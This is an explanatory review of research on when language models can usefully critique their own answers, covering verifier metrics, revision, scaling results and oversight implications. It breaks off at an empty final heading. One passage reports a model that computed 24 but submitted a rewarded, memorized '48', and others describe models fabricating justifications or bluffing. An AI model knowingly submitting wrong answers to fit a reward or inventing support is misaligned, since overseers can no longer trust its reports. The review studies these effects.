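# When language models can usefully critique their own work

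## What self-critique is and why a threshold is expected

Self-critique is a language model's assessment of its own output. It may be a verdict of right or wrong, a score, or a written list of flaws, and developers use it to choose among answers or to prompt a revision. This can make the result better or worse, depending on the model, the task and the training.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each outcome. In one, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, answered a school word problem. Christina invites 16 friends to a party, needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests will not come, and pays $2 a bag. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, counting the absences twice, and got 9 bags and $18. The researchers then told it to review its answer and find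 problems. Its explanation of the mistake was muddled, since it denied that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem states. But its new calculation gave the correct answer of 12 bags and $24.

In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. After receiving the same instruction to find problems, it reported an error that did not exist and changed its answer to $37.50.

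### Roles and terms

Researchers describe such exchanges in terms of a generator, which produces an answer, and a verifier, which judges it. In self-critique, a single model plays both roles. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind with separate components for these roles. A generator writes a solution, a verifier examines it and a reviser reworks it, until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. All three call a Gemini model.

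Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, a verifier can identify what is wrong with it. In one example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the task was to summarize the setting of a story about a king. The answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, and a revised answer added that the kingdom is in Minecraft. The researchers treated judging whether an answer has flaws, writing a critique and revising the answer as separate tasks, since a model may manage one and fail at another.

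Intrinsic self-correction is revision by the same model with no outside help. External feedback is any help from outside: a person's comment, another model's judgement, the result of running a program, a search engine, or the correct answer. Early reports of success often blurred this distinction. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of revision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 got 75.9% right at first. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising, its score rose to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself, its score fell to 75.1% after one round. The gain had come from the answer key, which protected correct answers from revision. Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University draws a similar lesson in Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*: self-correction is limited mainly by a model's ability to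 detect its errors, which it must do before it can correct them.

### Kinds of model, compute and sampling

A base model has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the text in a very large body of writing. Further training turns it into an instruction-trained model, which responds to requests and questions, or a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before its answer and often checks that reasoning as it goes. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It grows with model size and the amount of text, so researchers use it as a single measure of scale.

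Written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, can help a model reach an answer as well as explain it. A model produces text piece by piece and can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece. The text it has already written becomes input for what follows, so a model that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems it cannot solve in one step.

Models also generate text with some randomness, so the same question can yield different answers. In best-of-N selection, a model produces N answers to a question, a verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. Among eight independent samples, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A verifier that always recognised a correct answer would therefore raise the success rate from 30% to about 94%, one that chose at random would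 leave it at 30%, and one that tended to score wrong answers higher would lower it.

### The argument that self-critique cannot work

There is a simple argument that a model should never find flaws in its own work. Pointing out a flaw requires the knowledge or skill to recognize it, and the model already had whatever knowledge and skill it has when it wrote the answer. It would have avoided any flaw it could recognize, so the remaining flaws are ones it can't. Asking it to look again can therefore only reproduce those flaws or introduce new ones.

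Saunders and colleagues raised this objection to their own project of having models critique their own answers. They had trained one model on both tasks, so the writer and the critic had the same abilities. Huang and colleagues later called this a paradox and asked why a model that can correct itself does not give the correct answer in the first place.

Saunders and colleagues replied that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, just as checking a solution can be easier than finding one. If so, the argument is wrong to assume that a model that can see a flaw will also have avoided it.

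### Why checking can be easier than answering

The comparison comes from computational complexity theory, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Computer scientists usually conjecture that NP is larger, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. Saunders and colleagues tested a model on one such problem, in which it must assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that every clause holds. Their example has nine variables, which allow 512 combinations. The proposed answer set g to true and both f and a to false, which broke the clause "not g, or f, or a". A critic can see this by looking up only three values, while the writer had to satisfy all the clauses together, and fixing one clause can break another.

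*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning in general, where a generator must discover a whole chain of steps to the conclusion, while a verifier only has to check that the chain is valid. The comparison is limited because a verifier must check every clause before accepting an answer, even though one broken clause is enough to reject it. Many answers, such as a summary of a story, also do not divide into clauses that can be checked one at a time.

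Recognition can also be easier than recall. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, for example that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease named "Blue Striped Axzazari". After each round of training, the models were asked to produce each fact and, separately, to judge whether a proposed version was right. With little exposure they could do neither. With more, they could judge facts that they almost never produced, and with enough exposure most of them could do both. The researchers supplied the proposed versions, so the experiment does not directly test whether a model can recognise its own mistakes.

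Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, came closer to that test. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 said no and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which actually equals 9685. Asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Across three sets of such questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had made in support of wrong answers, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The researchers attribute these false claims to the order of writing. GPT-4 began about 96% of its answers with "yes" or "no", before doing any work, and then produced a justification to fit.

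This is good evidence that a model can fail to use an ability it has. It is weaker evidence that the model judges claims well, because every claim in the follow-up questions was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The researchers had also picked out the doubtful claim for the model, which is part of a critic's job.

A stranger case contradicts the assumption that a model will avoid a flaw it can see. The February 2026 system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 describes how, during training, the model calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but wrote "48". It then wrote that it kept putting 48 by accident, calculated 24 again, and finally submitted 48. The training process had mistakenly rewarded 48 as the answer, and Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it had memorized that number. Anthropic did not see such behaviour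 in ordinary pilot use.

There is a mathematical version of the reply too, from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They turn a base model into a judge by a simple rule: count a text as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. They prove that

rate of errors in generation ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging − |V|/|E| − δ,

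where δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated and is usually small after pretraining. If |V|/|E| is small as well, a model that generates errors 10% of the time yields a judge that is wrong at most about 5% of the time.

This result gives only limited support for self-critique. The judge in the theorem is tested on an even mixture of valid texts and errors picked at random from E. In self-critique, the errors are ones the model has just written, and it tends to write what it considers probable. A judge that accepts whatever the model considers probable will therefore tend to accept those errors. Even if judging is easier than generating on average, it may still be hard when the errors are the model's own.

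### Why the benefit may start late and later fade

A task can be easier to check than to do and still be too hard for a particular model to check. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answer to the yogurt problem, it correctly found a cost of $2.50 a day, but then multiplied by 15, the number of two-day periods in the month, instead of by 30. The review required the same sort of arithmetic as the problem itself. Missing knowledge causes a similar failure. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if an error comes from a gap in what the model has learned, its own feedback cannot supply the missing information.

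So there is reason to expect a lower threshold of ability, below which self-critique is useless even though the model answers some questions correctly. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in the smallest base models they tested, which gained nothing from filtering their answers by their own judgements. Scale may not be enough to cross the threshold, because answering and checking are partly separate skills. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that rewarding a model for correct final answers does not by itself teach it to check proofs. Their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws in them.

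Strong models are expected to have a different problem, which is that they leave few errors for self-critique to fix. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. The remaining errors may also be ones the model can't catch. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 100 answers and its checking would catch 30 of them. If it checks only when asked, self-critique can find those 30. If it has learned to check and repair its work while answering, only the 10 errors that its checking misses reach the final answer. A second check of the same kind then finds little or nothing, even though the model is better at checking than before.

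Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, offer this as an explanation for the small gains they measured when recent reasoning models judged their own answers. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Counting phrases cannot show that the checks worked, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. A result in *Critique-Coder* (2025) is consistent with it. Training in critique made a small programming model write better programs, but when the model wrote ten programs for each problem and critiqued each one 64 times, the critiques brought no further improvement.

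The fading is not inevitable, because the second check can be of a different kind from the first. Feng and colleagues found that a reasoning model could recognise flaws it had missed while generating, once they separated its final answer from the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may encourage a model to bluff, or that a long line of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is. Separate calls to the same model still often missed subtle flaws in *QED* (2026), which describes another system for writing proofs.

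People who oversee AI systems need to know when self-critique works, because they increasingly have to judge work that is too long or too difficult for them to check alone. A model that could point out its own errors would show them where to look. But if the model's critiques miss the errors in its answers, overseers will trust the work more without having checked it any better.

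## How to measure whether a model checks better than it answers

The simplest way to score a verifier is to count how often its verdicts are right, but this can be misleading. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and then approves every answer, 90% of its verdicts are right, but it has caught no errors. A verifier that catches errors can score lower. Suppose one approves 95% of the correct answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, it rightly approves 855 and rightly rejects 40, so its accuracy is 89.5%.

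It is better to measure a verifier separately on correct and wrong answers. The true acceptance rate, T, is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A model that approves everything has T = F = 1, and one that tosses a coin has T = F = 0.5. The two rates are equal whenever the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, so a verifier should be judged by how far T exceeds F.

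These rates depend on the answers as well as on the verifier. As Davidson and colleagues point out, "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London", and a model's own mistakes are usually more like "London".

The rates also depend on how strict the verifier is. Many verifiers give a score, and the experimenter sets the threshold for acceptance. Raising the threshold lowers both T and F. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses, among other measures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

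### Correcting for chance

Davidson and colleagues correct a verifier's accuracy by subtracting the score it would get by always giving the likelier verdict. If a share w of the proposed answers is wrong, the corrected score is

(1 − w)T + w(1 − F) − max(w, 1 − w).

When 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, a verifier must be right more than 90% of the time to score above zero, but when half are wrong, it only needs to be right more than half the time. The researchers' experiments used an even split, which reduces the formula to (T − F)/2. This score is positive exactly when T exceeds F.

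The verifier with T = 0.95 and F = 0.60 scores 0.175 when half the answers are wrong, but −0.005 when only 10% are. It has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but with so few wrong answers to find, it rejects slightly more right answers (4.5 per 100 answers checked) than wrong ones (4). Whether that makes it useless depends on what happens to the answers it rejects.

### Filtering answers

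One option is to discard a rejected answer and have the model try again until the verifier accepts something. Lu and colleagues designed verifier gain for this case. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. Of all the answers, a share pT is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)F is wrong and accepted, so

verifier gain = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) − p.

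The gain is positive when the fraction is larger than p. Dividing both sides of this inequality by p and multiplying by the fraction's denominator gives T > pT + (1 − p)F, and subtracting pT from both sides leaves (1 − p)T > (1 − p)F. So if the model gets some answers right and some wrong, the gain is positive exactly when T exceeds F, however accurate the model is.

The same verifier has T = 0.95 and F = 0.60. If the model is right 60% of the time, then out of 100 answers the verifier accepts 57 correct ones and 24 wrong ones, so 70.4% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 10.4 points. If the model is right 90% of the time, the verifier accepts 85.5 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, so 93.4% of the accepted answers are correct. That is a gain of 3.4 points, even though the verifier is less accurate in this case than blanket approval.

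Verifier gain assumes that the model can retry as often as it needs to. Lu and colleagues compared it with the improvement from actual retries, and it was a better predictor with ten attempts than with three. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for N attempts at a question. It applies when the system submits a randomly chosen accepted answer and fails if the verifier accepts none:

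success rate = (pT / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where s = pT + (1 − p)F is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. At p = 0.6, a single attempt succeeds 57% of the time. This is worse than the 60% without a verifier, because the verifier discards some correct answers and nothing replaces them. Two attempts give 67.8% and three give 69.9%, already close to the ceiling of 70.4%. Iyengar found the same kind of loss in data from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where filtering a single attempt cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

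### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap of Song and colleagues generalizes the same idea. The verifier scores each possible answer to a question, and the score determines the answer's weight. Multiplying the model's probability of each answer by that answer's weight, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one, gives a new distribution. The gap is the average quality of answers drawn from this new distribution minus the average quality of the model's original answers.

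In their experiments the weight was usually 1 or 0. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question, kept those whose score passed a threshold, and compared their accuracy with that of all 128. They note that the gap must be positive if the weights correlate with quality on every question. For verdicts of right or wrong, this condition again means that T exceeds F.

The relative gap divides the improvement on each question by the maximum possible improvement, then averages the result over questions. Song and colleagues introduced it because a very accurate model has little room to improve, but the measure is biased in favor of more accurate models. When verdicts are right-or-wrong and all questions are equally hard, it equals p(T − F)/s, which rises with p even if T and F stay the same. The verifier in the example has a relative gap of 26% at p = 0.6 and 34% at p = 0.9.

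A relative gap that grows with model size is therefore not enough to show that larger models check better, since some of the growth may come from better answers. However, Song and colleagues expect the errors of a very accurate model to be subtle, which would raise F and shrink the gap.

The table gives the results for this one verifier, with T = 0.95 and F = 0.60 throughout.

| Measure | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
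| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 73.0% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy of approving everything | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 70.4% | 93.4% |
| Verifier gain | 10.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the room left | 26% | 34% |
| Success with one attempt and no retry | 57.0% | 85.5% |

Researchers must also decide whether to pool answers to different questions. Suppose a model always gets an easy question right and a hard one wrong, and the verifier approves every answer to the easy question and almost none to the hard one. After pooling, nearly all the accepted answers are correct, compared with half of all answers, so the verifier gain is almost 50 points. But retrying doesn't help, because the model never answers the hard question correctly. Song and colleagues' gap compares answers within each question, and here it is zero.

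A verifier like this can recognise hard questions, which helps in deciding when to withhold an answer, but it can't pick the better of two answers to the same question. In Iyengar's software data the difference was modest, with an AUROC of 0.79 when all tasks were pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

### Comparing answers, verdicts and critiques

To compare a model's ability to answer, judge and write critiques, Saunders and colleagues measured all three by the quality of the final answer. They avoided plain accuracy, partly because it doesn't separate recognising a bad answer from recognising a hard question.

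The generator's score, G, is the average quality of a single answer. The discriminator's score, D, comes from best-of-N selection, in which the model submits whichever of N answers it rates least likely to contain a flaw. The main results use two answers. For the critique score, C, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person then judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the least serious flaw is selected. On artificial tasks such as addition, a program that has access to the correct answer replaces the person.

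If D is higher than G, the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. If C is higher than G, its critiques help a person do the same. If D is higher than C, the model can detect poor answers better than it can explain what is wrong with them. That difference matters for oversight because a person can check a stated flaw but has to trust a score.

If a verifier judges each of two answers right or wrong, and picks at random when its verdicts agree, D − G equals p(1 − p)(T − F). The choice only matters when one answer is right and the other wrong, and such pairs are most common when p is near 0.5. The verifier in the example would add 8.4 percentage points at p = 0.6 but only about 3 at p = 0.9.

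The comparison between D and C slightly favors C. When C is measured, a person throws out the invalid critiques, so the model can suggest flaws it has little confidence in without being penalized. No one filters the discriminator's judgments in this way. Saunders and colleagues regard the filtering as a real advantage of having a person involved, but it also allows C to exceed D even if the model is no better at explaining flaws than at detecting them.

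### When revision helps

Revision can also destroy a correct answer, as it did in the yogurt problem. Let r be the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separated these two abilities, measuring how often a model keeps a correct answer (1 − b) and how often it corrects a wrong one (r). As Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sets out, they combine with the starting accuracy:

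change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pb.

Suppose a critic fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones. If 60 of 100 answers are right at first, revision fixes 12 and breaks 6, for a gain of 6 points. If 90 are right at first, revision fixes 3 and breaks 9, for a loss of 6 points, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. If r is the fraction of wrong answers fixed and b is the fraction of right answers broken, revision lowers accuracy when initial accuracy is above r/(r + b), which is 75% here.

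Two of Zhang's results show how much the starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers on the GSM8K word problems and changed 19% of its right ones to wrong. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35% of its wrong answers, on the BoolQ yes-or-no reading questions, and changed only 5% of its right ones to wrong. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose 25.5 points from 17.4%, while the larger one's fell 1.1 points from 89.3%, because the larger model had far fewer wrong answers to fix.

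The figure of 17.4% is very low for that model on such easy problems. Some of its apparent repairs may have been correct answers that the scoring program could not read the first time. Zhang warns that how an experiment extracts answers can change these counts.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if r and b stay the same in every round of revision, accuracy approaches r/(r + b) wherever it started. In the example, a model that starts at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84% and then 80.4%, both approaching 75%. The researchers used a single round of revision to predict accuracy in later rounds, and their predictions closely matched five real rounds on a range of models and tasks. But they prompted revision only by asking the question again, so this is evidence more about reconsidering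 an answer than about writing a critique of it.

Answering again can fix many errors without any critique. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and when asked to revise, it ignores its first answer and starts over. It will fix 60% of its wrong answers and break 40% of its right ones, leaving its accuracy at 60%. The share of wrong answers fixed therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the share of right answers broken.

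If a model revises only the answers it rejects, the verifier's two rates limit r and b: it can fix at most 1 − F of the wrong answers and break at most 1 − T of the right ones. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.60, these limits are 40% and 5%. T > F guarantees that filtering with unlimited retries will help, but it doesn't guarantee that revision will. When a filter rejects a correct answer, the model gets another chance at the question, whereas a reviser may replace the correct answer with a wrong one and submit that.

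### Three standards of usefulness

Self-critique can be useful by at least three standards. The weakest is discrimination, meaning that the model tells its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance (T exceeds F, or the AUROC is above 0.5).

A stronger standard is improvement, which means acting on the model's judgements gives better results than ignoring them. A model can discriminate and still fail this standard, because improvement also depends on what happens after a rejection. The example verifier lowers the success rate when only one attempt is allowed, and a reviser can spoil more right answers than it fixes wrong ones when most answers are already right.

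A critic's usefulness also depends on how people weigh the correct answers it breaks against the wrong ones it repairs. Zhang proposes giving a broken answer more weight than a repaired one where it does more damage. If a broken answer counts double, the critic that gained 6 points at p = 0.6 has no net gain, because its 6 breakages cancel out its 12 repairs.

The most demanding standard is reliance, which a critic meets if it misses so few errors that someone can take its approval as a reason not to check further. The odds that an answer is right are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and approval multiplies these odds by T/F. For the example verifier, T/F is about 1.6, so if the model is right 90% of the time, approval raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 14 to 1. However, the verifier still approves six of every ten wrong answers.

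For 99% of approved answers to be correct, the odds must be 99 to 1. Starting from 9 to 1, T/F must be 11, so with T at 95%, F would have to fall from 60% to below 9%. For the model that is right 60% of the time, F would have to be about 1.4%. A high share of correct approvals is also not enough by itself, because a model that is right 99% of the time can reach 99% by approving every answer, without catching any errors.

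Retrying until the verifier approves does not solve this. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied retrying on programming tasks, with incomplete tests as the verifier. More attempts do not make a wrong program less likely to pass, so the false acceptance rate limits accuracy however many attempts the model makes. The questions that need many attempts also tend to be the hard ones, where an approved answer is least likely to be right. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, only 7.7% of the answers that the example verifier approves will be right.

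Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models, it could be zero when the penalty was larger than the value of a correct program, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

Asking the same verifier several times may not help either. If the example verifier gives three independent verdicts and the majority decides, T rises from 0.95 to 0.993, but F also rises, from 0.60 to 0.648, so T/F falls slightly. Requiring all three verdicts to be favourable works much better, cutting F to 0.216, but only if the verdicts are independent. Iyengar points out that an answer that misleads a judge once tends to mislead it again; if the verdict is the same every time, three approvals provide no more evidence than one.

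## Model size and the first signs of useful self-critique

Larger models are usually better critics, but their answers are harder to criticize because their remaining mistakes are subtler. Self-critique improves with size only if the critic improves faster than the mistakes become harder to find.

### Early experiments with written critiques

Saunders and colleagues compared these two effects in 2022, using five OpenAI models. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The researchers collected more than 6,000 such questions about more than 2,000 passages, and trained each model on human examples of answering, judging, critiquing and revising. Ranking the models by size would have been unfair because they had learned from different text before this training, so the researchers ranked them by loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts examples it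 has not seen.

People found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries and in fewer than 70% of the strongest models'. When researchers paired critics and writers of different strengths, stronger models wrote helpful critiques more often, but their summaries were also harder for any critic to fault. When models critiqued their own flawed summaries, larger models still wrote a higher share of helpful critiques, so their ability to critique improved faster than their flaws became harder to find.

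This share measures how often a model can name a real flaw when told to look for one. The models had to critique every summary, even a perfect one, so the result doesn't measure how often they would report a flaw that wasn't there if they could approve the summary instead. The human judgements were also incomplete, since people who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

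Saunders and colleagues repeated the test on four artificial tasks: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula, putting words in alphabetical order and answering reading-comprehension questions. Self-critique generally improved with model size on these tasks too, but less consistently. They saw no strong reason to think the improvement was a fundamental trend, and did not know whether it would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

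Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, reported something closer to a threshold. They asked models to judge about 3,000 answers to mathematical, programming and factual questions. Only the large models did noticeably better than guessing, and even the best were poor at judging their own answers. But the researchers made the test hard by choosing questions on which a model gave the right answer about as often as its most common wrong one, and where possible they used that wrong answer as the one to judge. A small model could fail this test and still catch its cruder mistakes in ordinary use.

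### Revising an answer and explaining its flaws

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques led to better summaries. The model revised its summary either directly or in response to its own critique, then kept the revision only if it judged the new version less likely to contain a flaw. People preferred the results of both methods to the original summaries when the models were larger, but revision had little or no effect with smaller models. When the researchers removed the option to keep the original, the small models' critique-based revisions were especially bad.

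The critiques may not have caused the larger models' gains. Critique-based revision beat direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. That takes extra computation, which the model could instead use to write more revisions. When it wrote eight direct revisions and picked the best, the results were as good as with critiques, and possibly better.

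Increasing model size also did not close the gap between detecting a poor answer and explaining what is wrong with it. On the summaries, the models' scores identified the better of two answers more reliably than their critiques did, by about the same margin at every size. Results on the artificial tasks were mixed, with scores more reliable on the logical formulas and critiques more reliable on addition and reading comprehension.

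Saunders and colleagues took the result on summaries as a sign that even large models may detect flaws they do not put into words. They also gave a less worrying explanation. A model might rate a summary lower because its style resembles that of a writer whose summaries often contain flaws, without having detected any particular flaw that it could describe in a critique.

### The gap across model families

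The OpenAI models had all been trained to critique. Song and colleagues instead studied base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On two mathematics tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH, each model gave 128 answers per question and judged every answer once with each method.

The researchers compared several ways of asking the model for a judgement. In the multiple-choice format, the model wrote no reasoning, and the score was the probability it gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the written formats, it briefly justified its judgement and then gave either a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the tournament format, it compared answers two at a time, and the one it preferred advanced to the next round.

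With written scores, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the relative gap by roughly the same amount within a model family. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The table gives some of the GSM8K results. The gap in the multiple-choice column is calculated by keeping the 30% of answers to each question with the highest scores, and the other gaps by keeping answers that scored at least 8 out of 10.

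| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gap, multiple choice (points) | Gap, written score (points) | Relative gap, written score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | −2.0 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
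| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 12.2 |

Song and colleagues describe the rise in the relative gap as monotonic, meaning it never reverses. That is slightly too strong, because Qwen-1.5 7B has a smaller relative gap than the 4B model. With a passing score of 9 instead of 8, the 7B model's relative gap is just below zero.

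Some of the rise comes from better answers, because the relative gap is roughly p(T − F)/s, which includes the accuracy p. Dividing by p gives a rough measure of the checking alone. This is about 6, 20, 18 and 18 for the four Qwen-2 models, so their checking improves sharply between 0.5B and 1.5B and then levels off. For Llama-2 it is about 3, 8 and 25, so checking improves with each increase in size. Dividing by p overcorrects slightly, because a verifier accepts more of an accurate model's answers, which raises s. The larger Qwen-2 models may therefore still have improved slightly at checking.

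Multiple choice was much less predictable than the written formats. It improved the 7B Qwen-1.5 model's results by 7.2 points but made the 14B model's worse, while written scores improved both by a little under 2 points. The formats also caught partly different errors. Keeping only answers that passed both multiple choice and the written score raised the gain for Qwen-2 1.5B to 7.7 points, more than either method alone.

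The trend did not reliably extend to models with further training. Song and colleagues found no steady rise in the instruction-trained versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. They found one in Llama-2, but with only three models. Developers may already have used a model's judgements of its own answers in this further training, so it is hard to say what another round of judging should add.

### Can the smallest models judge their own answers?

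Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve in this way. They report that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have zero or negative gaps under nearly all verification methods. Their detailed results support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has a negative gap in six of eight settings. The other two models have positive gaps in seven of eight. Under multiple-choice verification, Qwen-2 0.5B gains 4.6 points, almost twice as much as Qwen-2 72B.

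The results do fit the narrower claim that none of the three models gains as much as one point from written verdicts or scores. This may be because these models have some information about which answers are right but cannot write a useful review. To write a review, a model must follow instructions and reason through the solution, whereas multiple choice only requires a probability for one word. This explanation would agree with Song and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs a minimum of instruction-following and reasoning ability.

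A model's estimates of whether its answers are correct can contain useful information that is hard to use. When the researchers accepted every answer to which Qwen-2 0.5B gave at least a 70% probability of being correct, accuracy rose by 3.8 points, but when they raised the cutoff to 80%, it fell by 6.6 points. Anyone relying on this model would have to choose the cutoff carefully, using some questions with known answers.

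### Changing the critic and the writer separately

In self-critique, changing the model changes both the critic and the answers. To separate the two, Song and colleagues had Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models judge answers from other models in the same family. The gap grew with verifier size when the generator was held fixed, and shrank with generator size when the verifier was held fixed. Saunders and colleagues had found the same effects with written critiques.

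The second effect has since appeared with a stronger verifier. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o judged answers from generators of different strengths, and the gains were high for the weak and medium generators.

These two effects explain why the absolute gap doesn't necessarily grow with model size. A 72B model is better at checking answers than a 7B model, but it has to check its own answers, which contain fewer and subtler errors.

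### Trivia and Sudoku

On some tasks, models of every size gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers. Song and colleagues tested the models on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using multiple-choice verification. The Qwen-2 models answered between 7% and 41% correctly. No model in any family gained as much as one point from filtering, and some outside the Qwen-2 family lost one or two. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same piece of knowledge to check a fact as to supply it.

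Davidson and colleagues say their experiment with invented facts qualifies this result, because the gap they found appeared only at some levels of exposure. A test like Natural Questions mixes facts that a model has been exposed to rarely, sometimes and often, so a gap in the middle group could be hard to see in the average.

Self-critique should help with Sudoku, because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues used 4-by-4 grids and asked the models to reason in writing both when solving and when checking. Among the Qwen-2 base models, the 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B versions gained essentially nothing from filtering. The 72B version solved 8.8% of the puzzles on average, and filtering raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points, nearly tripling it.

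The researchers suggest that the smaller models had seen many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku, and lacked the reasoning ability to work out how to do it. But size alone was not enough. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B have the same number of parameters and solved almost the same share of puzzles, 1.6% and 1.7%. Filtering raised the newer model's accuracy to about 7% and halved the older one's. Correct answers were so rare that a few puzzles could have changed these figures a lot, but the figures don't support the idea that a 70B model can check Sudoku.

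### Repeating the process

A model can also learn from its own judgements. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers the models had accepted, then had the improved models answer and judge again. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in all four models, from 7B to 72B. With multiple-choice judgements, a 7B model's gap almost disappeared after one round.

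The models' answers also became less varied. After training, a model was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts. It had settled on wrong answers to some questions because its verifier kept accepting them. The 7B model did not lose variety when its answers were checked against the correct ones, but it did when the 72B model was the verifier, because that model also accepted some wrong answers.

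In the first round, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models rose by more than the gap could explain, because the models had learned to format their answers as the scoring program required. Studies that measure self-improvement only by accuracy after training can therefore overstate what a model learned from its own judgements.

### Tests on newer models

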